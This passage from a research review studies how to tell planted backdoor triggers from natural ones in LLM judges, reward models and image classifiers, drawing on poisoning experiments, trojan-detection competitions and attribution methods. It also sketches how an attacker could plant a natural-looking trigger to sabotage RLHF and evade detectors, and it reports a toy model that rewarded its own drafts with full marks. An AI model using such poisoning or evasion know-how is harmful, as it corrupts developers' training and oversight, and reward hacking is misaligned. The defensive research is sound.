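| Minimal | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Partial | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

With full access, the rare word got top marks for 93.8% of responses. Poisoning only 1% of the data still produced top marks for 81.2%. The trigger also raised scores when the researchers put it in the instruction or the marking criteria and poisoned the training data to match. With minimal access, however, the rare word got top marks for just one response in 80 and the other two triggers had no useful effect, so a planted trigger can be much weaker than a good master key.

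Poisoning sometimes changed the judge's ordinary behaviour. Tong and colleagues measured how often the judge's score for a clean response exactly matched GPT-4o-mini's. The clean judge matched it 42.5% of the time. When the attacker had full access, the rate was 45.0% after poisoning with the rare word, 33.8% with the style trigger and 25.0% with the sentence structure. For a judge that compared two responses, the rate fell from 78.8% to 53.8%, a drop that routine testing would probably catch. The samples had only 80 items, so changes of a few points mean little.

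The "before" scores are harder to interpret because the paper's text and a table caption differ on how they were produced. According to the text, a clean judge scored the same triggered responses, which would show that "cf" has no effect until someone plants it. According to the caption, the chatbot was clean as well, in which case the "before" responses didn't contain the trigger.

### Both kinds in one reward model

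*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested a planted trigger and some unplanted ones on the same model, a 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr had released with 10% of its data poisoned. The test pairs were all ones the model had ranked correctly at first, and they came from the harmlessness data and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false answers.

Adding the planted trigger "SUDO" to the prompt reversed the reward model's preference in 92.5% of the harmlessness pairs and 96.9% of the TruthfulQA pairs. Unplanted triggers reversed it in only 26.6% and 23.9% of the pairs, even though the researchers tried up to five combinations on each pair. Each combination added a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users."

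The same phrases had a larger effect on three reward models that nobody is known to have poisoned. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Harmlessness: correct at first | Of these, reversed by phrases | TruthfulQA: correct at first | Of these, reversed by phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned 7B | 73.9 | 26.6 | 63.6 | 23.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 36.0 | 28.4 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 33.1 | 28.4 | 71.9 |
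| Beaver-7B | 53.0 | 76.0 | 14.4 | 99.4 |

An unplanted effect can therefore be as strong as a planted one. However, the highest rates come from models that did worse than chance on TruthfulQA. These models may have ranked the few pairs they got right by such narrow margins that any change could reverse the order. The phrases also have a meaning, unlike "SUDO". A warning that an answer is misleading gives a reader some reason to doubt it, so not every reversal is clearly a mistake.

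The planted and unplanted triggers also differed inside the poisoned model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They suppressed the 200 features whose activity rose the most when a trigger was present. This restored 95.1% of the harmlessness pairs that "SUDO" had reversed, but only 50.4% of those that the unplanted phrases had reversed. The researchers think "SUDO" acts through a small set of features.

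A second repair, which used all the features to learn a correction to the score, had the opposite result, restoring 92.0% of the pairs reversed by phrases and 21.3% of those reversed by "SUDO". Both methods need examples of the trigger in advance, and the comparison includes only one poisoned model, so it is too early to treat either pattern as a sign that a trigger was planted.

### Comparing the properties

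The table summarises how the two kinds of trigger compare. Only some of the properties have test results for both.

| Property | Planted triggers | Unplanted triggers | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of string | Whatever the attacker chooses | Mostly answer openers, punctuation and formatting | Both |
| Effect on other models | None on similar clean models, strong on models trained on the same poisoned data | Often strong, but varies by string and model | Both, but few tests of planted triggers |
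| Effect beside a full answer | Can be strong | Much weaker in most judges | Both, on different tasks |
| Dependence on the question | Little for "SUDO" | Often large | Both |
| Dependence on the prompt template | Unknown | Often large | Unplanted only |
| Strength and uniformity | From almost no effect to over 90% | The same | Both |
| Effect of related strings | Strong for style triggers, unknown for single words | Common but uneven | Both in part |
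| Removal by generic negative examples | Unknown, possibly less complete | Usually large | Unplanted only |

An odd-looking string is weak evidence that someone planted it. Attackers can use ordinary language, as Sanderson and colleagues did, and could just as well choose "Solution". Unplanted triggers usually look like parts of answers, partly because researchers looked for such strings. *AdvJudge-Zero* searched only likely text, whereas the gradient search by Christian and colleagues found near-nonsense.

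Transfer to other models is more informative, but it depends on how those models were trained. "SUDO" had no effect on clean versions of the models that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, while some master keys fool judges from several developers. Nobody seems to have tried "SUDO" or "cf" on a broad range of unrelated reward models. A planted trigger can also work on models from different developers if they share poisoned training data. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models from Mistral, Alibaba and Meta on the same data, and all three then gave "cf" average scores between 4.7 and 4.9. If the attacker had chosen "Solution" as the trigger, it would have worked on many clean judges too. By contrast, Bukharin and colleagues found exploits in clean reward models that failed on closely related ones.

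The "cf" trigger raised the scores of complete responses, whereas most master keys lose much of their effect when they accompany a wrong answer. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Tong and colleagues put the trigger at the start of open-ended responses, while *AdvJudge-Zero* put its strings after wrong answers to questions with a known solution. No one has reported how a poisoned judge scores "cf" as the whole answer. An attacker who wanted the trigger to work only by itself could presumably add training examples that pair it with wrong answers and are marked as wrong. Among clean judges, Omni-Judge often accepted wrong answers with a string at the end, so testing a string alongside a full answer doesn't establish whether it was planted, either.

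A planted trigger may depend less on the question than a master key does. "SUDO" worked about equally well on the harmlessness pairs and on TruthfulQA, although the attackers had poisoned only harmlessness data. Zhao and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for a master key could vary greatly with the test set and with whether the prompt included the question. Nobody has tested whether planted triggers still work when the prompt template changes, so we can only guess that they differ from master keys in that respect. An attacker might also make a trigger specific to one template by poisoning only examples that use it. Some clean judges, such as Llama-3-70B, accept many master keys on every test set, so a string that works regardless of the question was not necessarily planted.

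Planted triggers and master keys overlap almost completely in strength. In the poisoned 7B model, "SUDO" was about four times as effective as the warnings and endorsements, but the attackers had planted it in 10% of the data. With less access to the data, Tong and colleagues got weak or inconsistent effects. The triggers in published attacks are probably also stronger than planted triggers usually are, since researchers choose settings in which the attack works. Clean judges accept "Solution" for anywhere from almost none to over 90% of the questions. A developer who finds a very strong and uniform trigger therefore can't tell from those traits whether it was planted.

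Strings related to an unplanted trigger often work too, although small changes in wording can make a large difference. The planted style trigger in *BadJudge* also worked on responses that were not in the poisoned data. *GREAT* (2025) goes further and designs RLHF backdoors to respond to emotional language triggers that the poisoned data doesn't contain. For single-word triggers such as "SUDO", the studies don't report whether similar words work. Few of them would be expected to, but that is an inference. Even a narrow effect would not distinguish planted triggers from unplanted ones, because the clean judge General-Verifier often accepted "Thought process:" but rarely accepted similar phrases.

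The last property is whether generic negative examples remove the trigger. Zhao and colleagues showed that such examples can remove most master keys, but nobody has reported the same experiment on a planted trigger. The nearest evidence comes from Tong and colleagues, who fine-tuned their most heavily poisoned judge on clean data. The share of triggered responses with top marks fell from 93.8% to 6.3%, but the average score was still 2.79, compared with 1.51 before poisoning. Averaging the judge's weights with those of a second judge, which was also poisoned, lowered the average score to 1.62 and removed all the top marks.

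Further training can weaken a planted word even if the word does not appear in the new training data. A low score after training does not mean that the backdoor is gone. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean reinforcement learning appeared to remove a backdoor from the policy, but the backdoor worked when the preference data was poisoned too. The same may not hold for judges, because they tested a policy and not a reward model. If an attacker planted "Solution", examples like those of Zhao and colleagues would probably remove it along with the natural master keys. Some unplanted triggers persist. Omni-Judge, for example, still accepted many strings after the first attempt to harden it in *AdvJudge-Zero*.

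### Planting a trigger that looks natural

An attacker could imitate a master key in every respect by using an answer opener as the trigger. None of the poisoning experiments above did this, but their results suggest that it would work. Rando and Tramèr succeeded with every string they tried, and Tong and colleagues showed that a judge can learn to reward a trigger in the answer.

An attacker could reverse the repair by Zhao and colleagues by labeling its solution openings YES. The resulting trigger would look like ordinary answer text and would work as the whole response. Similar phrases would probably work too, because the poisoned examples would contain many of them. Many clean judges already accept such phrases, so the trigger would also appear to transfer to unrelated models. A developer who compared the trigger with the table above would find nothing unusual.

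Some attackers would also have a practical reason to choose a common phrase. Suppose the aim is to ruin a training run without any access to the policy. The trigger then needs enough exposure, meaning rewards per step at the start of training. If the policy writes "cf" as its answer once in a million responses, and the judge accepts the word 94% of the time, the exposure at 256 responses per step is

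256 × 0.000001 × 0.94 = 0.00024

If the policy stops after "Solution" in 1% of responses and the judge accepts that equally often, the exposure is 2.4, just above 1.92, the lowest level that led to exploitation in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues. These propensities are hypothetical, but they show why a rare word is a poor choice for this attacker.

Planting a trigger that imitates a master key, such as "Solution", suits sabotage better than private use, because anyone can use it and developers who know about master keys may test for it or train their judge to reject it. An attacker who wants secret and lasting control over a judge's scores is better off with a rare word and a chatbot trained to write it, as in *BadJudge*.

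An attacker may not need to poison anything if a developer plans to use a judge that already accepts "Solution", because the attacker can exploit that weakness. The judge would then be unpoisoned even though someone had used its trigger deliberately.

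## Natural and injected backdoors in classifiers and language models

People who scan classifiers for backdoors found unplanted triggers years before anyone described master keys. They call planted triggers "injected" and unplanted ones "natural". They usually scan by trigger reconstruction, in which they search a suspect model, without knowing the planted trigger, for inputs that behave like one.

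### Searching clean models

Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse software. They then took 20 known types of injected backdoor and looked for natural counterparts. For a patch on an image x, they searched for a trigger of the form

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where m sets which pixels change and δ sets their new colours. An optimiser adjusted both until the classifier put as many images as possible in a chosen target class. A penalty rose steeply as the patch approached a size limit, and a natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than its injected counterpart. Most searches used between 100 and 300 images, and success was then measured on the whole test set.

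Every model had at least one natural backdoor, with 315 in total. In one classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the target label for 93.8% of 50,000 images. For comparison, Tao and colleagues used a poisoned model whose injected patch covered 4.6% of the picture.

The table shows success rates, in percent, for some of the trigger types in 20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

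| Type of trigger | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Faint change to the whole image | 95.5 | 73.5 | 99.6 |
| Small patch | 88.3 | 75.9 | 95.5 |
| Blended pattern | 86.4 | 61.3 | 99.9 |
| Colour filter | 68.0 | 29.5 | 94.4 |
| Slight warping | 31.5 | 18.9 | 46.4 |

These figures slightly overstate how well the triggers work, because each is the best result over five or six target classes. The top row is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because a person might also call a picture an aeroplane if half of it shows one. The patches are stronger evidence, and so are the results for text, where all 14 classifiers had a trigger of ten words or fewer that worked more than 80% of the time.

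Three scanners designed for injected backdoors found only 24, 53 and 65 natural backdoors in the downloaded models. They missed the rest because they look for patches, not because they can tell natural triggers from injected ones.

Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, so models trained on the same clean data can share triggers, just as models trained on the same poisoned data do.

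Natural triggers were also harder to remove with repairs designed for injected ones. One such repair, fine-pruning, deletes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model briefly. It hardly affected the natural backdoors, probably because they rely on features that the model also uses for ordinary images. Retraining on reconstructed triggers worked better, cutting the success rate of patches on one classifier from 95.0% to 26.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. A trigger's response to fine-pruning might therefore help show whether it was natural or injected, although an attacker who builds a trigger from ordinary features would defeat that test.

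### Alternative triggers in poisoned classifiers

A search of a poisoned model can also find a trigger that nobody planted. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, built such triggers by hand. They smoothed the poisoned classifier by adding random noise to each image, removing the noise with a second network, and taking the most common prediction over many repetitions. They then computed large changes to an image that made the smoothed classifier mislabel it. These changes often contained dense spots of colour, which a person could crop or copy to make a new trigger patch.

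They tried this on six ImageNet classifiers poisoned by three different methods. The table compares the success rates (in percent) of the planted patch and the best hand-made one.

| Poisoning method | Two classes: planted | Two classes: alternative | Five classes: planted | Five classes: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 91.6 | 98.8 | 72.6 | 89.2 |
| Hidden trigger | 94.0 | 99.8 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
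| Clean label | 90.0 | 93.8 | 59.0 | 67.9 |

The alternative patch worked more often than the planted one in every case. Some alternatives shared colours with the planted patch, but others looked quite different. One planted black-and-white pattern worked 75.8% of the time, while two noisy patches that didn't obviously resemble it worked 88.6% and 83.0% of the time.

Patches made the same way caused few errors on clean classifiers. Since the researchers chose the patches themselves and knew what to look for, they also ran a study with 15 people who had a computer science background but no experience with backdoors. The five who used the smoothed images correctly labeled 89% of 50 simple classifiers as clean or poisoned. The patches they made worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and caused errors 6% of the time on clean ones.

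Tao and colleagues found triggers in every clean model, which seems to conflict with these results, but their search was much more powerful. They optimised every pixel over hundreds of images, while Sun and colleagues cropped patches from a handful. A crude search may find triggers only in models where they are unusually easy to find, such as strongly poisoned ones. The effort needed to find a trigger may therefore be better evidence of poisoning than whether a search succeeds, but only if someone has run the same search on comparable clean models.

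### Separating natural triggers from injected ones

*EX-RAY* tries to determine whether a trigger found by a scanner is natural or injected. Suppose the trigger makes a classifier mistake class V for class T. A natural trigger probably works by adding the features that normally distinguish T from V, as when a patch resembling a junco's beak makes the classifier label a hummingbird as a junco. An injected trigger can be any pattern, so it should involve other features.

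The method, called symmetric feature differencing, compares two sets of neurons. It looks for the smallest set whose activations, when swapped between images of V and T, also swap the classifier's verdicts. This gives a mask M₁, with a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. It then does the same for images of V with and without the trigger, which gives a mask M₂. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

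sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. A further check tests whether each mask can do the other's job. The swap has to work in both directions, because a trigger can succeed by hiding the features of V as well as by adding those of T.

The table shows the effect on models from the TrojAI competition. The rates are percentages calculated from the published counts, first for a scanner called ABS alone and then for ABS with the extra test.

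| Round and trigger | Clean models flagged: ABS | With the test | Poisoned models caught: ABS | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, patch | 39.5 | 3.4 | 92.0 | 71.7 |
| 2, filter | 53.1 | 5.8 | 94.2 | 73.9 |
| 3, patch | 41.3 | 9.1 | 93.3 | 79.4 |
| 3, filter | 66.3 | 7.7 | 84.5 | 59.1 |
| 4, patch | 70.4 | 10.5 | 95.8 | 73.4 |
| 4, filter | 74.6 | 9.1 | 91.7 | 67.0 |

The test removes most false alarms, but it also clears many poisoned models. In round 2, for example, it reduced the number of clean models flagged for patches from 218 to 19 (out of 552) and the number of poisoned models caught from 254 to 198 (out of 276).

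Even the lower false-alarm rates are high for a developer checking downloaded models. If 10 of 1,000 models contained an injected patch, a scanner with the round 2 rates would catch about 7 of them and flag about 34 clean models, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Without the extra test, it would catch 9 and flag roughly 390 clean models.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how large a trigger the scanner allows. Injected patches in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When ABS allowed triggers of up to 3,200 pixels to avoid missing the largest patches, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

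A similar test could be run on an LLM judge, with responses that deserve a NO as class V and responses that deserve a YES as class T. If "Solution" changed the same neurons as a correct answer does, that would suggest a natural trigger. An attacker could still evade the test by planting a trigger that resembles a correct answer.

According to the TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues, reconstruction performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. It struggled when several triggers led to the same output and when an attacker had designed the trigger to resemble ordinary data. In a language-model round from April 2024, two teams reached an AUC of 1.00, ranking every poisoned model as more suspicious than every clean one. But their cross-entropy scores of 0.28 and 0.32 mean that they typically gave the right verdict a probability of only about 75%.

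Teams in that round had to say whether a model was poisoned, and a team can answer correctly with a string that the attacker never used. Two other competitions on language models compared the strings people found with the planted ones.

### The 2023 trojan detection challenge

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model, to produce 100 harmful target outputs, each in response to any of ten planted triggers. Participants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Unlike the participants, real investigators seldom know what output an attacker wanted.

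*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures how closely the output for a submitted string matches the target. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. Both scores use BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and range from 0 to 1.

The winning team's REASR was 0.987, so its strings nearly always worked, but its recall was only 0.167. Random sentences similar to the example triggers would have had a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because unrelated sentences share some words by chance. One method with a REASR of 0.03 still got a recall of 0.131. Recall that low is no sign that a method found any planted triggers. Most teams had a REASR near 1, so their searches nearly always found working triggers, but they almost never recovered the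 planted ones.

Maloyan and colleagues looked for a measure, such as how strongly a string forced the target output, that would single out the planted triggers, but they found none. In the practice models, changing a few tokens of a planted trigger gave a better trigger. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, where the planted triggers were harder to improve on, but many still fell short of the best nearby string.

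The search did reveal one trace of the planting. Teams that started from the planted trigger for one target found a working string for a different target much faster, even when the two triggers and targets had nothing in common. Fine-tuning may have linked the triggers inside the model. But a team needs a known trigger to use this shortcut, and the strings it finds may still differ from the planted ones.

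Later work has not closed the gap between working triggers and recovered ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by a participant in the challenge, reports that the best recall was only 0.027 above random sampling. It suggests, without measuring it, that the gap grows with model size because a larger model has more ways to encode a trigger that looks like normal behaviour.

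*MLRC-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can solve machine learning research problems, includes a related competition on models that write code. The models contain tens of secret triggers, each at most ten tokens long, that make them write malicious code. Entrants receive the code that each trigger produces. The competition again scores recall separately from attack success.

### Planted jailbreaks scored by a reward model

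A competition in 2024 gave participants less information about each trigger but made the triggers much stronger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama 2 chatbots that the organisers had poisoned through RLHF. Each obeyed harmful requests that ended with a secret string. The organisers poisoned 25% of the training data, whereas Rando and Tramèr had needed about 5% for a working attack.

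Participants searched for a string that made the chatbot's responses as harmful as possible across all questions. A clean reward model, trained on the same data without the poison, scored the responses, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. This model only measured harmfulness, because the triggers were in the chatbots. The table shows average scores on 2,300 private test questions.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger's score | Best submission's score | Anyone recover it exactly? |
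|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CalatheaOrnata" | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | No |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | No |
| "SpyL4bb" | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | No |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | One entrant |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | All but the "!" |

The leaderboard lists 58 scores from 12 submissions. In 27 cases, the submitted string changed the score from its no-trigger level by at least half as much as the planted trigger did. Only one of these strings matched the planted trigger exactly, and another lacked only the exclamation mark. Some others contained fragments of the trigger. For the first chatbot, six strings reached the 50% threshold, including "primitiveVigentDragakh", and none resembled the planted trigger, "CalatheaOrnata".

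Rando and colleagues write that only one submission outperformed a planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows two, both of which beat "ILoveAppleJuice". The stronger one shared no token with that trigger. For the other four chatbots, no one found a string stronger than the planted trigger. This differs from the 2023 challenge, where small edits often improved the planted triggers, and the heavy poisoning is a likely reason.

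The entrant who recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" compared five chatbots that had been fine-tuned from the same model, each with a different trigger. Most investigators would not be able to make this comparison. Fine-tuning had moved the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far, so comparing the chatbots showed which tokens these were. The winning team used a similar comparison to cut a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the chatbots.

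For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the comparison found only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The entrant guessed "Global" and "ing", using the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English. So the closest recoveries relied on information beyond the suspect model's behaviour. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real investigator is unlikely to have several sister models poisoned in different ways, and ask for methods that work without them.

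### A phrase that wins 180 of 200 comparisons

A small example shows why a finished model may contain no information about a trigger's origin. Suppose a reward model adds a weight w to the score of any response with a certain phrase. Its training data includes 200 comparisons between responses that are otherwise equal, and the response with the phrase wins 180 of them. Under the usual preference formula, the phrase wins with probability

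P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

Training chooses w to make the data as probable as possible, which means maximising

180 ln P + 20 ln(1 − P)

The maximum is at P = 180/200 = 0.9, so

w = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

This is a large effect. If a response would normally lose to a better one nine times out of ten, adding the phrase would make it win half the time.

The 180 wins could all be honest choices by annotators who liked the phrase. Or honest annotators might have been indifferent and chosen it 100 times, and an attacker then reversed 80 of the 100 losses. Either way, the training data contains 180 wins and 20 losses, and the weight is ln 9. If the rest of the data and the training procedure are also the same, the two models are identical, and no test of the model could show which history produced it.

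With more data of the same kind, the developer would know the size of the effect more precisely but still wouldn't know who caused it. For example, with 1,800 wins in 2,000 comparisons, the standard error of w would fall from about 0.24 to 0.07.

Most attacks don't reproduce natural data this closely. An attacker who plants the trigger "cf" leaves examples that look odd beside ordinary preference data. A developer could look for those examples, but would need some idea of what ordinary data looks like.

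### What detectors have to assume

Khaddaj and colleagues make this argument using ImageNet. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in the dataset. The altered pictures were plausible and still correctly labelled, but classifiers trained on the altered dataset leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Tennis balls already have a similar effect in the unaltered dataset, since adding one to another picture can make a classifier output "tennis ball". Nothing in the data identifies the hats as an attack and the tennis balls as natural.

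Khaddaj and colleagues also show how attackers can violate common assumptions behind backdoor detectors. Some detectors assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's activations, which an attacker can prevent. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others look for examples that don't help accuracy on clean data, but an attacker can choose correctly labelled poisoned examples that do help. Some methods guarantee protection by assuming that a model can generalise well from common features alone. Real datasets also contain important features that appear in only a few examples, so these guarantees cover only small attacks.

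The detector that Khaddaj and colleagues built looks for the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with a feature when exactly k training examples have it. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the difference that one more example makes. The assumption is that the trigger has a higher strength than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples. An attack that fails this condition is less of a loss to the detector, they argue, because some natural feature would then make a better trigger anyway.

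They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight kinds of poisoning and trained 100,000 small models for each, usually on random halves of the data. The assumption held in seven cases. In the eighth, a random half of the data still contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem.

In one of the eight cases, the poisoned classifier labelled only 19.9% of triggered images correctly. Removing the 10% of training examples that the method ranked as most suspicious, then retraining, raised that figure to 85.1%. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 86.6% to 85.1%.

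This method would be difficult to use on a reward model. It needs the training data, and training anything like 100,000 copies of a model with billions of parameters is infeasible. Clean data also has a strongest feature, and because the method removes the examples it ranks as most suspicious, it would remove examples from a clean dataset too. It can therefore reduce the harm from a strong trigger without establishing that anyone planted it.

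### Backdoors that a search can't find

Khaddaj and colleagues study triggers that an investigator can see but can't attribute, while Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that a search of the model doesn't reveal. Sun and colleagues argued from experiments in 2020 that a poisoned classifier has no truly secret backdoor, since anyone with access to it can build another trigger. Their conclusion holds for the attacks they tested, but not for a backdoor that depends on a cryptographic key.

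Goldwasser and colleagues list several ways in which such backdoors differ from the adversarial examples that arise in ordinary training. The backdoor can exist even when the training method is guaranteed to produce no adversarial examples. Triggering it can also take a much smaller change to the input. For an input with d numbers, a natural adversarial example needs a change of about √d, while the backdoor needs about d^ε for some small positive ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these changes are about 100 and 2.5, ignoring constant factors.

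Checking the training run might not expose the backdoor either. A trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm exactly and still insert the backdoor through its random choices, such as the model's starting weights. Maloyan and colleagues noted in 2024 that published constructions covered only toy models, though they thought these might extend to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

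A developer who finds only natural-looking triggers in a reward model therefore can't be certain that it has no planted ones. The risk depends on who trained the model, because these constructions require control over the training process or its randomness. A dishonest annotator who only supplies preference labels doesn't have that control.

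## Deciding whether a reward exploit was planted

Suppose a policy in training starts earning reward with an odd string, and the developer wants to know whether someone planted the exploit. Testing the finished judge can't settle this in general, so the developer also needs evidence from other models, the training data and company records. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly in order of increasing effort.

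| Evidence | Result that suggests planting | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The string itself | A rare word unrelated to the task | Attackers can choose common phrases |
| Reference models | The string works only in the suspect model | Some accidental exploits also fail on close relatives |
| Records | One supplier or account added the examples that caused the effect | Records can be incomplete or false |
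| Search of clean models | No clean model has a comparable trigger | This takes many clean models and an equally thorough search |
| Training data | Many wrong labels on examples with the string | Honest annotators and automated graders also make such mistakes |
| Retraining | Removing the suspect data removes the effect, and removing random data doesn't | This identifies a cause, not an intention |

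### Comparing models and strings

The best model to compare against is usually an earlier checkpoint of the same model. If that checkpoint already responded to the trigger, later training can't have created it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, made this comparison for OLMo 2, an open language model. After preference training, the model complied with 7.6% of harmful requests that ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The checkpoint from before preference training almost never complied, so preference training must have caused the behavior.

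That stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The case therefore concerns a policy rather than a judge, but reward models learn from the same kind of data.

Developers who download a judge rarely have its earlier checkpoints. A related model is a weaker reference because it may share the suspect model's accidental triggers or poisoned data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has a model known to be clean.

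Their own test compares strings within one model. They built about 800 poisoned language models and a matching clean version of each configuration. They then mixed the planted trigger with about 24,000 random tokens, tried each string on about 150 prompts, and ranked the strings by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This doesn't show that a developer could discover the trigger, since the test included it among the candidates. But a developer who has seen a policy use a string has a candidate to rank.

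The ranking is of little use when a model is easy to manipulate. In one poisoned safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict as the attacker wanted. In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that a high rank doesn't prove a trigger was planted. The opening brace that fools Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would also rank high, though it is an accidental trigger as far as anyone knows.

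Hughes and colleagues also looked for a trace in the weights. They calculate a number, σ₁, for how strongly a small change to the input can alter the weights' effect on a behaviour such as refusal. For a candidate string c, they then compute

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the string / σ₁ without it

Most planted triggers had a ratio of 0.8 or less, while most other effective strings had a higher one. But this comparison was between planted triggers and jailbreaks inside poisoned models, so the ratio may not separate planted triggers from accidental ones in a judge. In a model with a planted "Joe Biden" trigger, the unplanted names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22.

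### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how much a finding should change the developer's mind. If p is the probability of poisoning before the finding, a is the probability of the finding in a poisoned model, and b is its probability in a clean one, then

P(poisoned | finding) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of reward models are poisoned, and a search finds some trigger in every poisoned model and in 90% of clean ones. After a successful search, the probability of poisoning is

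0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

Among 1,000 models, the search would find triggers in all 10 poisoned ones and in 891 of the 990 clean ones. Finding a trigger would therefore raise the probability that a model is poisoned only from 1% to about 1.1%.

Now suppose that a leaked message from an annotator names a particular string before anyone has tested it. The string works on the suspect model. It would work in 90% of models that had been poisoned and in 0.1% of clean ones. Leaving aside what the message itself suggests, the probability is now

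0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 90%

The result also depends on the starting probability:

| Probability before | After finding some trigger | After the named string works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 11% | 99% |

### Why the probabilities are hard to know

The second calculation depends heavily on the figure of 0.1% for clean models, which would be very hard to measure. If the string fails on 20 clean models, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that it works on fewer than about 14% of such models. With b at 14%, the probability of poisoning falls from 90% to about 6%. To show that b is below 0.1%, the string would have to fail on about 3,000 clean models in a row.

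How the developer found the string also matters. Suppose nobody had named it in advance, and the developer tried 1,000 strings that each had an independent 0.1% chance of working on a clean model. At least one would work on 63% of clean models. Even if the search always succeeded on poisoned models, a success would raise the probability of poisoning only from 1% to about 1.6%. A string that a policy discovers in training is weak evidence for the same reason, because the policy has tried a great many responses and kept what worked.

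The developer must also decide which clean models to use for comparison. Clean judges differ widely in which strings they accept, so a sample of unrelated judges could make an ordinary weakness of one model family look very unusual.

The probability of a given test result in a poisoned model is also hard to estimate, because real attacks may differ from published ones. The share of reward models in use that are poisoned is unknown too. Multiplying the evidence from several tests can make the estimate less accurate if the tests overlap. For example, a rare word looks odd and is also unlikely to work on other models, so these two findings shouldn't count as independent.

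### Retraining without the suspect data

A developer with the training data can remove the suspect examples, retrain the model and see whether the effect disappears. The comparison should include a second model retrained after removing the same number of randomly chosen examples, because any change to the data might alter the result.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used this method on a small Qwen2.5 policy with a planted habit of replying "QZXBT" to the nonsense word "frobnitz". A short round of fine-tuning introduced the habit, and extra reward for some responses containing "QZXBT" then strengthened it. Removing the responses with extra reward and retraining lowered the rate of the planted reply by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing equally many random responses had no effect in any run. In the first run, the policy retrained without the extra-reward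 responses still gave the planted reply to about 65% of test prompts, because the fine-tuning had already taught it. Retraining can therefore measure how much each source contributed to the habit.

One retrained model is not enough, though, because an exploit that disappears after one round of retraining may have disappeared by chance. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs that differed only in random seed produced the habit on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which Zhong describes as mostly a toy project, Zhong (2026) trained one small model 60 times to score its own answers. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently, and one model learned to declare that its draft was complete and deserved full marks. Results may vary less when a judge is retrained on fixed labels, but the developer would still need several runs to know.

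Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the removed examples came from an attacker.

### Finding the examples responsible

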